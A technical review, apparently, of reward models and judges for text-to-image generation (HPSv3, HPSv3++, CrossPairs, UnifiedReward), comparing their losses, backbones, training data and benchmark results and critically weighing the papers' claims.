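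Zhou and colleagues' own scorer, LLaVA-Reward, adds a layer to Phi-3.5-vision, a VLM with 4.2 billion parameters. As in LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens come before the prompt, so the prompt can't influence them. The added layer compensates through cross-attention, in which the model's final state, which reflects both image and prompt, attends to the original image tokens. A linear layer then computes the score. Zhou and colleagues froze the image encoder and the language model and trained a separate set of small add-on weights for each criterion, such as alignment or safety. They gave up the model's ability to write text in exchange for faster scoring.

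On the alignment pairs of MJ-Bench, a test for image judges, LLaVA-Reward picked the right picture 66.1% of the time and VQAScore 63.2%. On TIFA160, a set of pictures with human ratings of faithfulness, VQAScore was slightly ahead, with 71.6% to 71.3%. These results don't settle which method is better, partly because the two scorers also differ in backbone and training data. When ties are left out, HPSv2.1, a CLIP-based scorer, beats both on MJ-Bench alignment with 70.1%. LLaVA-Reward's cross-attention raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 55.2% on safety and from 87.3% to 91.1% on visual defects, but lowered it from 68.2% to 66.1% on alignment.

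### A loss that allows for doubtful labels

The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the two scores in a pair apart even when the annotators made a mistake or could hardly choose. HPSv3 uses a loss that can reduce this pressure. For each picture, the added network returns a mean and a standard deviation, and the score is a Gaussian (normal) distribution instead of a single number. Ma and colleagues adapted the idea from *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), which developed it for scoring the answers of language models. The probability that people prefer picture A to picture B becomes

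P(A preferred to B) = ∬ σ(r_A − r_B) N(r_A; μ_A, v_A) N(r_B; μ_B, v_B) dr_A dr_B.

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry sigmoid, and N(r; μ, v) is the density of a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v. The formula averages the sigmoid of the difference between the two pictures' scores over all possible draws from their distributions. The loss is still the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice.

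The double integral simplifies because the difference between two independent Gaussian scores is itself Gaussian, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance v_A + v_B (*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, 2025). The table shows what happens as the standard deviations grow if the mean scores are 5 for picture A and 3 for picture B.

| Standard deviations of A and B | Standard deviation of the difference | P(A preferred) | Loss if people chose A | Loss if people chose B |
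|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 1.86 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 1.04 |

With standard deviations of zero, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. When the difference has a standard deviation of 5, many draws put B ahead of A, and averaging over all the draws pulls the probability towards one half. The last two columns show the effect on training. If people chose A, a wide spread raises the loss, so training narrows the spread. If they chose B, a wide spread roughly halves the loss, so training widens it. When a label is unexpected, training can therefore reduce the loss partly by widening the spread, and needn't change the means as much.

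The sigmoid stops HPSv3 from becoming too certain by keeping its probability for these two pictures from rising above 0.88, however small the standard deviation gets. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a Gaussian model without this limit. It divides the difference in means by the combined standard deviation and looks up the result in the cumulative normal distribution. For the same pictures, it gives a probability of 0.66 when the combined standard deviation is 5 and 0.98 when it is 1, and the probability approaches 1 as the standard deviation shrinks further.

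The variance never changes which picture the model predicts people will prefer. Because both distributions are symmetric, the predicted probability that people prefer A is above one half exactly when A has the higher mean. The new loss can therefore improve pairwise accuracy only by improving the means. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on Pick-a-Pic, where each label comes from a single user, and by 0.7 points or less on three other test sets.

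### Separating the backbone from the data

Ma and colleagues trained three backbones under conditions they describe as identical. The table compares the backbones' pairwise accuracy on four test sets with that of the published PickScore and HPSv2.

| Scorer | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14, retrained | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
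| Qwen2-VL-7B, Bradley–Terry loss | 66.1% | 70.6% | 85.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, uncertainty-aware loss (HPSv3) | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |

Using a VLM is evidently not enough by itself to beat the retrained CLIP consistently, and the size of the model may matter more. On HPDv3, the 7B VLM beats CLIP by 13.4 points, but the 2B VLM beats it by only 2.8 and loses to it on the three other test sets.

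The retrained CLIP is also a suspiciously weak baseline. PickScore and HPSv2 use a CLIP of the same size and had no HPDv3 training data, yet both beat it on HPDv3. The retrained version also trails PickScore by 6.6 points on Pick-a-Pic, even though its training data should have included 350,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs. Training settings that suit a VLM with 7 billion parameters may work badly for CLIP. They may also have hurt the 2B model, whose 57.9% on ImageReward is barely above the 57.1% of unmodified CLIP. Alternatively, CLIP may be unable to learn well from such a varied mixture of pairs. Either way, the 13.4-point gap probably overstates the backbone's contribution.

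In the paper's supplement, Ma and colleagues also report training the 7B model only on older datasets, which allows a better comparison with CLIP-based scorers trained on the same data. The table shows accuracy on HPDv3.

| Training data | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 65.3% (HPSv2) | 66.6% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 65.6% (PickScore) | 64.9% |
| HPSv3's 1.5 million pairs | 63.5% (retrained) | 76.9% (HPSv3) |

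With the older data, the VLM is at most 1.3 points better than CLIP and sometimes worse. The large gain appears only when the 7B model is trained on the new data. The most plausible explanation is that the larger VLM can learn from varied pictures and prompts in a way that CLIP can't, but confirming this would require training a carefully tuned CLIP on the same 1.5 million pairs. Part of the gain must also come from the choice of test set, because the HPDv3 test pairs resemble HPSv3's training pairs and not those of the older datasets.

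Disagreement among annotators makes the backbones harder to compare on the older test sets. Wu and colleagues found that one person's choices on HPDv2 matched the average choice of several people 85.0% of the time. HPSv3 already scores 85.4% there, so the test set could hardly measure the gain from an even better backbone.

### HPSv3++: newer pictures and unlabelled data

A newer backbone of about the same size helped little. *HPSv3++* (2026) replaced HPSv3's Qwen2-VL-7B with Qwen3-VL-8B, and accuracy on HPDv3 rose only from 76.9% to 77.6%. On two new test sets of images from Qwen-Image, a recent generator, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.2% for aesthetics and from 73.3% to 67.4% for following the prompt.

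Those test sets belong to HPDv3++, a dataset of 212,000 preference pairs. Annotators saw six Qwen-Image pictures for each prompt and picked the best and the worst, once for aesthetics and once for faithfulness to the text. Both pictures in a pair therefore come from the same generator, as they do in best-of-n selection and fine-tuning, whereas HPDv3 mostly compares pictures from different generators. The developers discarded a pair when both HPSv3 and another VLM disagreed with the human choice. This removes mistakes but also real disagreements between people and models, so the accuracies on these test sets are probably too high.

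Training had two stages. In the first, the developers trained the whole model on HPDv3++ while protecting what it had learned from HPDv3. At each step they computed two gradients, g_new from the new data and g_ref from HPDv3. If the two conflicted, meaning that their dot product was negative, they removed the conflicting part:

g = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref.

For example, if g_ref is (1, 0) and g_new is (−0.6, 0.8), the update uses (0, 0.8), which still follows the new data but no longer moves against the old. After this stage, accuracy was 76.5% on HPDv3, 74.7% for aesthetics and 79.8% for text-following, so the model had learned about the new pictures while losing little of what it had learned from the old ones.

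In the second stage, the developers froze the image encoder and the language model and trained the layers around them, partly on unlabelled pictures. Some of these pictures came from generators of different strength, and others from generators at several points during fine-tuning. The scorer also received an estimate of the generator's capability and the current fine-tuning step as inputs. The developers had noticed that scores for unfamiliar pictures tended to be close together, which makes good and bad pictures hard to distinguish, so one part of the loss rewarded a wider spread of scores among pictures for the same prompt.

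Accuracy on HPDv3 then rose from 76.5% to 86.7%. The ranking part of the loss is a likelier cause than the wider spread, because maximising the spread in a separate test left accuracy at about 77.5%. The ranking part used only pairs of pictures from different generators. These pairs had no human labels, so the ranking presumably came from the generators' known strength. HPDv3's test pairs also compare different generators, so a scorer can do well on them by recognising the stronger generator without judging the picture.

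That can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy also rose on pairs where both pictures came from Qwen-Image, to 79.1% for aesthetics and 88.1% for text-following. The text-following increase is puzzling, because the human labels in this stage covered only aesthetics. The results also depended heavily on the small network that estimates the generator's capability. When the developers pretrained and froze it, accuracy on HPDv3 was only 77.8%.

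In the developers' user study, 12 annotators compared images from two versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts, one fine-tuned with HPSv3 and the other with HPSv3++. They preferred the HPSv3++ version in 77.5% of comparisons. However, HPSv3++ scores depend on the step number given to the scorer, so scores from different points in a training run are not directly comparable. Raising the step number from its lowest to its highest value widened the spread of scores for the same SDXL images from 1.24 to 1.60.

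### Changing the training target on a CLIP backbone

A scorer can also improve without a VLM. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, kept CLIP-H, PickScore's backbone, but changed what it learned to predict. They argue that CLIP penalises detailed pictures because it favours pictures that contain the same information as the prompt. They approximate its score as the information that the picture and prompt share, divided by the square root of the product of the total information in each. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain picture with only those 4 units scores 4/√(4 × 4) = 1, while a detailed picture with the same 4 units and 12 more scores 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.5. The formula only roughly models CLIP, but it shows why unrequested detail could lower the score.

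Ba and colleagues' alternative target measures only how much of the prompt the picture contains, so extra detail doesn't lower the score. They took 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, had language models add detail to them, and generated a new picture from each with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They always gave the new picture the full score of 1. They scored the two original pictures based on their CLIP similarity to the prompt, capped at 1, and never let the picture that users had rejected score higher than the one they had preferred. They also trained a second model to rank the three pictures without the prompt. The final score is the product of the two models' outputs.

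This combined scorer reached an average accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 79.0% for PickScore, but the average is misleading:

| Comparison | Origin of the label | PickScore | Ba and colleagues' combined scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred original over rejected original | users' choices | 74.8% | 66.4% |
| New picture over preferred original | set by the researchers | 75.4% | 100% |
| New picture over rejected original | set by the researchers | 86.9% | 100% |

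The entire gain comes from pairs where the researchers had decided in advance that the new picture was better. The new pictures all came from one generator, so a scorer could reach 100% on these pairs by detecting its style. On the pairs that people had judged, the new scorer did worse than PickScore. PickScore also ranked the new, more detailed pictures higher most of the time, which weakens the claim that preference-trained CLIP scorers penalise detail.

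The fine-tuning results are more convincing. Ba and colleagues used the scorers as rewards to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, then had ten annotators compare images for 300 prompts. The annotators preferred the generator trained with the combined scorer to the original in 67.3% of cases, and to one trained with PickScore in 71.4%. Both rewards used a CLIP backbone of the same size, so the improvement must have come from the training data and targets. The comparison did not include a VLM scorer, so it does not show how close a CLIP-based scorer with better targets could come to HPSv3.

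## Keeping visual reasoning during preference training

People often choose between two pictures based on looks, so a scorer can predict many of their choices without checking the pictures against the prompt. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training a VLM on preference pairs makes it worse at this check, and that adding training pairs with one picture and two captions prevents most of the loss.

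### One picture, two captions

Su and colleagues gave each scorer pictures paired with a true caption and a false one, and counted how often the true caption scored higher, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. How good a picture looks can't affect the result, because both captions are scored against the same picture. The captions came from existing test sets. Winoground and SugarCrepe test which objects and attributes a picture contains and how they combine, WhatsUp and part of CV-Bench test positions, and CountBench and another part of CV-Bench test counting.

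The table also shows accuracy on ImageRewardDB, the preference dataset used to train ImageReward. The Winoground figures are higher than those in the VQAScore tests because each choice counts separately here.

| Scorer | ImageRewardDB | Whole caption suite | Winoground | WhatsUp | CV-Bench counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
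| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| VQAScore | 56.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 84.6% | 63.4% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 56.6% | 89.4% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

The CLIP-based scorers perform close to chance on Winoground and on tests of position. HPSv3 does much better on both, but it is worse than older scorers at some easy tasks. When SugarCrepe's false caption mentions an extra object or attribute, HPSv3 prefers the true caption 79.9% of the time, compared with 89.9% for CLIP and 96.1% for ImageReward.

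The untuned VLM's score is the probability it assigns to "Yes", as in VQAScore. HPSv3 is 10.2 points better than the untuned VLM at predicting preferences and 12.9 points worse on the caption suite. Su and colleagues conclude that preference training destroyed much of the VLM's visual reasoning.

However, they probably compared HPSv3 with the wrong model. They state that it started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL-7B in the HPSv3 paper. The metadata on HPSv3's model card lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that doesn't take images. But the card's description and training configuration name Qwen2-VL, as does the configuration on the HPSv3 software package's page. Part of the 12.9-point gap may therefore come from improvements between two generations of Qwen.

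### Controlled runs on a smaller model

Su and colleagues avoided this problem in their own training runs by testing the same model before and after training. They took a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, added a linear output layer, and trained it on ImageRewardDB for three passes with the Bradley–Terry loss. They froze the image encoder and changed only the last nine layers of the language model, about a third of its parameters.

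Accuracy on ImageRewardDB rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but accuracy on the caption suite fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The largest drop was on WhatsUp, from 91.2% to 73.2%. A second VLM, SmolVLM2-2.2B, fell from 76.1% to 69.4% on the suite after the same training. The training therefore does lower accuracy on the caption suite, though by less than the comparison with HPSv3 suggests.

It is less clear whether the VLM forgets how to interpret pictures. The researchers read the untuned model's judgement from its "Yes" probability, but read the trained model's from a new, randomly initialized output layer. The trained model may still contain the information without the new layer using it. Earlier checkpoints did worse on the caption suite than later ones, which fits this explanation, whereas gradual forgetting should produce the opposite pattern.

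### Three repairs that fell short

The researchers first tried to limit how much training could change the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction to it has 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768. Rank-8 LoRA kept slightly more visual reasoning than ordinary fine-tuning but lost some preference accuracy. Using rank 2, or training only the last four layers, kept a little more visual reasoning and lost a little more preference accuracy. No version came close to the untuned model on the caption suite.

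Next they averaged the weights of the untuned and trained models:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × untuned weights + λ × trained weights.

Preference accuracy was highest at λ = 1, which is the trained model. On the caption suite, the mixtures did worse than a straight line between the two models' results would predict, especially at small λ. The untuned model has no output layer for scoring, so every mixture used the trained model's. That layer was fitted to the trained model's internal states and may work badly on those of the mixtures, which could explain the poor results at small λ.

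The third attempt dropped the added layer and trained the probability of "Yes" directly. This kept most of the visual reasoning, but preference accuracy was about 2 points lower than with an added layer. The loss may have caused the shortfall. Su and colleagues applied the Bradley–Terry sigmoid to the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the predicted chance that people prefer a picture can't exceed σ(1), or 0.73, however clear the choice is. Log-odds have no such ceiling, so an answer-token scorer trained on them might fit preferences better, though the paper does not test this.

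### Why same-image pairs help

Su and colleagues' solution, CrossPairs, uses the format of their test for training. Each pair has one picture, a true caption and a false caption, and the scorer learns to rate the true one higher. To see why this helps, split the score s of picture x with prompt c into two parts:

s(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c).

Here a(x) is the picture's average score over all prompts, so it reflects qualities such as sharpness and lighting that don't depend on the prompt. The remainder, m(x, c), measures how much better or worse the picture scores with this particular prompt. For an ordinary preference pair, with preferred picture x₁ and rejected picture x₂, the score difference in the Bradley–Terry loss is

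s(x₁, c) − s(x₂, c) = [a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c)].

For one picture with true caption c₁ and false caption c₂, it is

s(x, c₁) − s(x, c₂) = [a(x) − a(x)] + [m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂)] = m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂).

Suppose a scorer ignores prompts, so the prompt-dependent part of its score, m, is always 0. The image-only part, a, is 4 for an attractive picture and 1 for a dull one. If people chose the attractive picture, the difference is 3, the predicted probability is 0.95 and the loss is only 0.05, which leaves little for training to correct. On a pair that uses the same image with different captions, a cancels. The difference is then 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, and the scorer can reduce that loss only by learning to use the caption.

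A preference for certain captions does not cancel, because the remainder includes it. If false captions were longer or clumsier than true ones, a scorer could detect them without using the picture. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, ran into this problem when they trained a scorer to prefer human captions to a model's captions for the same pictures. It scored 36% on a general test of multimodal scorers, which is below chance. Su and colleagues reduce the risk by making false captions that differ from the true ones in a single fact or in which object has which attribute:

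| Source | Pairs | How the false caption differs |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, rendered scenes of simple shapes | 8,750 | two objects swap attributes |
| SpatialSense, photographs | 9,712 | the spatial relation is reversed |
| VSR, photographs | 6,664 | the spatial relation is reversed |
| TallyQA, photographs | 10,318 | the count is off by one |
| ColorSwap, generated pictures | 2,000 | two objects swap colours |
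| ImageRewardDB | 119,765 | none (ordinary preference pairs) |

Same-image pairs make up 24% of the mixture's 157,209 pairs. They required no new images or annotations, because the source datasets already had labels. Su and colleagues did not vary the proportion, so the best mix for a larger model or dataset is unknown.

### What the mixture restored

The table compares the 2-billion-parameter model before training, after training on preference pairs alone, and after training on the mixture.

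| Test | Untuned | Preference pairs only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Whole caption suite | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.3% |
| Winoground | 75.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| WhatsUp | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% |
| CV-Bench relations | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| CV-Bench counting | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| CountBench | 82.8% | 82.9% | 90.2% |

The suite average returned to its original level without reducing preference accuracy, but the recovery was uneven. Counting accuracy ended well above where it started, which offsets losses elsewhere. Accuracy on Winoground recovered only about half of its loss. Accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial relations was even lower with the mixture than with preference pairs alone, although more than 16,000 of the added pairs cover spatial relations. On SmolVLM2, the mixture recovered 4.2 of the 6.7 points lost.

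The format of the extra data also matters. When Su and colleagues formatted the same sources as ordinary question-answering exercises and trained on them alongside the preference pairs, the model reached 82.2% on the suite and 65.2% on ImageRewardDB.

The caption suite resembles the new training pairs, so MJ-Bench is a more independent check. Each of its alignment pairs has two images generated for the same prompt, with human labels for which is more faithful. Adding CrossPairs to the training mixture raised the model's accuracy on these pairs from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy on actions rose from 61.5% to 68.4%, even though none of the false captions target actions. HPSv2.1, an older scorer, still did about 2 points better than the new model when ties were left out.

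### Results on GenEval

Su and colleagues report that their scorer beats the alternatives on GenEval by an average of 4.0% in best-of-n selection. The table shows the share of GenEval prompts satisfied by the picture each scorer picked from 50.

| Scorer | SD-Turbo | FLUX.1-schnell |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.3% | 75.7% |
| PickScore | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| HPSv2 | 57.9% | 71.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.2% | 74.9% |
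| VQAScore | 61.1% | 75.3% |
| UnifiedReward | 62.0% | 74.5% |
| HPSv3 | 62.4% | 75.5% |
| Su and colleagues' scorer | 64.5% | 78.1% |

The 4.0% is close to the average lead over all seven alternatives, but the lead over the best of them is 2.1 points with SD-Turbo and 2.4 with FLUX.1-schnell. With four pictures per prompt, the lead is about half a point, well within sampling noise. It exceeds two standard deviations only with at least 30 pictures per prompt for SD-Turbo and 40 for FLUX.1-schnell. The new scorer and HPSv3 did about equally well on Bagel, a stronger generator.

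For fine-tuning, the researchers used prompts from Pick-a-Pic and DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that needs only the scores of finished samples. They report an average lead of 5.5% on GenEval across two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SANA. When the reward came from their own scorer trained without CrossPairs, Stable Diffusion's GenEval result fell from about 46% after 10 training iterations to about 39% after 50. With the scorer trained with CrossPairs, it reached 61.5%. The same two scorers had differed only slightly in best-of-n selection.

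These gains may be smaller in ordinary use. Su and colleagues deliberately chose generation settings that give poor pictures before fine-tuning, which leaves more room to improve. GenEval also tests counts, colours and positions, the skills the added pairs teach. The fine-tuned Stable Diffusion had the best average on another benchmark, T2I-CompBench, but the researchers tested only its colour, position and counting prompts. They checked that the pictures still looked good with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which gave nearly equal scores with and without CrossPairs (6.42 for both versions of Stable Diffusion, and 6.41 against 6.50 for SANA). They did not ask people to compare the pictures.

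### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated these runs, but there is independent evidence for both the problem and the remedy. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), a prompt asked for a black-and-white image, but HPSv3 gave a colour picture 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. *Position* (2025) tested HPSv3 on deliberately unattractive photographs with prompts that described their style. On average, HPSv3 rated conventional pictures, generated from prompts without the style, 5.90 points higher than the matching photographs. In both cases the image-only part of the score evidently outweighed the match with the prompt. The same bias may explain why generators fine-tuned with HPSv3 drift towards photorealism.

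Before CrossPairs, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used false captions to train NegCLIP, a version of CLIP. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) explains that NegCLIP's loss adds captions with swapped or shuffled words to the wrong captions that the model must tell apart from each picture's correct one. CrossPairs need no text output, so they could also train a CLIP-based scorer, but Su and colleagues tried them only on VLMs.

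The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who froze Qwen3-VL models and trained only a linear output layer, mostly to judge written answers about pictures. A layer trained on 15,000 pairs of true captions and copies with small factual errors scored 2 to 5 points higher on two benchmarks than one trained on 15,000 curated preference pairs. Training can't erase anything from a frozen model, so the choice of pairs must also affect which of the model's information the output layer uses. The false captions have to be close to the true ones. When Li and colleagues used captions from other pictures as the false ones, the layer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model.

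Their results also suggest that benchmark averages are a poor basis for choosing a scorer. Two output layers trained on different halves of the edited captions had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at detecting hallucinations, and benchmark rank did not predict which layer would do best in best-of-n selection. Su and colleagues' figures show a similar mismatch. VQAScore beats HPSv3 on the caption suite, 79.2% to 76.5%, but HPSv3 picked slightly better pictures from both generators in the GenEval test.

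## Using one model to score, compare and critique images

HPSv3 and LLaVA-Reward return only a number, because their developers replaced the part of the VLM that writes text. A generative judge keeps that part, so it can return a score for one image, a choice between two, or a written critique, depending on its instructions. Developers train it on written judgements with the usual next-word loss for language models.

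### One pair of images, three outputs

*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a critique of two pictures of a boy eating ramen in a restaurant. The table shows a shortened version of the critique below two simpler, illustrative outputs for the same pair.

| Output | What the judge receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
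| Two scores | each picture on its own | Image 1: 4 out of 5. Image 2: 3 out of 5. |
| A choice | both pictures together | Image 1 is better. |
| A choice with a critique | both pictures together | Match with the prompt: 9 and 8. Aesthetics: 8 and 7. Authenticity: 9 and 7. Totals: 26 and 22, so image 1 is better. |

Scoring each picture separately suits large batches because it takes fewer calls to the judge. Ten pictures need ten calls, while comparing every pair needs 45, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. But written scores often tie. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, with no preference training, on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark of expert preferences. The model agreed with the experts on 59.4% of pairs when it compared the pictures and on only 26.5% when it scored each one alone. The second figure is far below chance, presumably because ties counted as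 errors. The paper also reports 58.0% for separate scoring, apparently after allowing for ties. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, as ArtiMuse does, would avoid most ties.

Having the model choose between images is more useful than having it score each one when the images are close in quality. A critique is worth the extra time mainly when someone will read it, for example to find out why a generator's images keep losing comparisons.

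### LLaVA-Critic

The forerunner of these judges rated text. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-Critic*, trained a VLM to judge other models' answers to questions about images. They built 113,000 training samples of two kinds:

- In 72,782 samples, the judge rates one answer. GPT-4o supplied both the score and the reason. In one example, the answer describes a small train as "traveling", and the critique points out that the train is stationary and gives a score of 85.
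- In about 40,100 samples, the judge compares two answers. The preferred answer came from human judgements, human corrections or GPT-4V's ratings, and GPT-4o then wrote a reason for the existing label. About 5,000 of these samples are ties.

Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the open VLM LLaVA-OneVision with one pass over these samples. The resulting model largely imitates GPT-4o, so it can serve as an inexpensive substitute but not as an independent check.

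### UnifiedReward

Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, extended the idea to generated images and videos. Their judge, UnifiedReward, started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision and learned from about 236,000 samples, nearly all from existing datasets:

| What the judge rates | Pairs | Single scores |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 36,000 | 32,700 |
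| Answers about images | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Generated videos | 10,000 | 56,600 |
| Answers about videos | 17,000 | 34,000 |

The model's task depends on its instructions. One prompt gives it a caption and a generated image and asks for an evaluation, while another gives it a caption and two images and asks for a comparison. For pairs, the model always answers in the form "image X is better than image Y". Wang and colleagues did not put the scores for single images on a common scale, so the model learned a different scale from each dataset. A developer who rewords the scoring prompt may therefore get scores that aren't comparable with earlier ones.

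All the single scores for generated images come from EvalMuse, a dataset in which at least three annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 and marked which elements of the prompt it contained. The model learned to give the overall score and the element labels, and to write reasons where a dataset included them. A direct answer takes about one second, and an answer with a brief reason takes about three.

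UnifiedReward can also produce training data for generators by combining its two kinds of judgement:

1. The generator makes ten pictures for one prompt.
2. The judge compares them in five pairs, which gives five winners and five losers.
3. The judge scores all ten. The highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser become one preference pair.

A poor image can win its pair if the other is worse, and the scores correct for this. Combining scores and comparisons takes 15 calls, whereas comparing every pair would take 45. The developers then fine-tune the generator with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely without using a reward during training.

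Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on the generator SDXL and measured the results with PickScore. On their scale, the original generator averaged 57.8. Fine-tuning raised this to 58.3 with randomly chosen pairs, 60.9 with scores alone, 62.9 with comparisons alone and 68.3 with both. Using both also scored highest on HPSv2 and ImageReward, but the researchers report no human ratings of these images.

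### Whether the tasks help each other

Wang and colleagues argue that learning to judge answers about images also helps a model judge generated images, and that skill with images carries over to video. They compared LLaVA-OneVision before training with versions trained on one task's data and with UnifiedReward, the version trained on all the data. Because training on all the data takes more steps, they added versions trained repeatedly on one task's data for as many steps as UnifiedReward. The table shows pairwise accuracy.

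| Task and test set | Before training | One task | One task, same number of steps | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | 53.2% | 64.0% | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Answers about images (VLRewardBench) | 29.6% | 47.4% | 49.0% | 66.1% |
| Generated videos (VideoGen-RewardBench) | 50.2% | 62.4% | 63.1% | 79.3% |
| Answers about videos (ShareGPTVideo) | 48.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

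(The paper labels the equal-steps result for generated videos as GenAI-Bench, but the other figures in that column match VideoGen-RewardBench.)

Longer training on the same samples explains only about one point of each gain. But UnifiedReward also had more than three times as many samples as the version trained only on generated images. Another of the paper's experiments compared datasets of nearly equal size. A model trained on 70,000 mixed samples, only 20,000 of which concerned generated images, reached 64.9% on GenAI-Bench images, compared with 64.0% for the model trained on 68,700 samples about generated images alone. Samples from other tasks are thus about as useful as more samples of the same kind, which matters when human labels for generated images are scarce. But much of UnifiedReward's lead probably comes from the size of its dataset.

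Even a model trained only to judge answers about images reached 61.8% accuracy on generated images. But the benefit depends on balancing the training data across tasks. When Wang and colleagues tripled the data for the other three tasks and kept the generated-video data at 10,000 samples, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.0% on generated images but fell from 71.5% to 69.8% on generated videos.

The backbone matters about as much as the mixture of tasks. Replacing LLaVA-OneVision with Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised UnifiedReward's accuracy on generated images from 70.9% to 76.0%.

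### UnifiedReward-Think: reasoning before the verdict

UnifiedReward gives at most a brief reason for its judgments. Its successor, UnifiedReward-Think, scores both images on several dimensions, explains each score, and adds up the scores to choose the better image. Few human-written examples of such reasoning exist, so Wang and colleagues trained UnifiedReward in three stages to produce it.

The first stage, the cold start, teaches the model the format of a step-by-step judgement. GPT-4o generated judgements in this format for pairs of images, and the researchers trained the model on 5,000 that reached the correct verdict. In the second stage, rejection sampling, the model generated its own reasoning for a much larger set of image and video pairs, and the researchers trained it further on the cases where its verdict matched the label.

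The third stage uses GRPO on the pairs that the model had got wrong. GRPO works here as it does for image generators, except that the samples are written judgements, eight for each pair. Each judgement gets 1 point for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers and 1 point for the correct verdict. If all eight follow the format and three are correct, the rewards are three 2s and five 1s, with a mean of 1.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.29 for each correct judgement and −0.77 for each wrong one, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight had the same reward, every difference from the mean would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

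| Version | Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | Answers about images (VLRewardBench) |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 70.9% | 67.5% |
| After the cold start | 68.6% | 66.9% |
| After rejection sampling | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| After GRPO (UnifiedReward-Think) | 72.5% | 73.8% |
| UnifiedReward-Think, answering directly | 71.9% | 73.1% |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO but no reasoning | 71.3% | 69.0% |

(The UnifiedReward paper reports 66.1% on VLRewardBench, with very different results by category, so the two papers probably tested different versions.)

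Training the judge to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning made it less accurate at first, and the gains came from training it on its own correct judgements. The model scores only 0.6 or 0.7 points higher when it writes out its reasoning than when it answers directly. Training on reasoning may matter more. On VLRewardBench, the finished model answering directly scores 4.1 points higher than a version that never learned to reason, but that version also skipped rejection sampling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A developer who needs a fast verdict can leave out the critique and keep most of the benefit.

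UnifiedReward-Think also can't declare a tie, because its training data contained none.

### UnifiedReward-Flex: criteria that depend on the prompt

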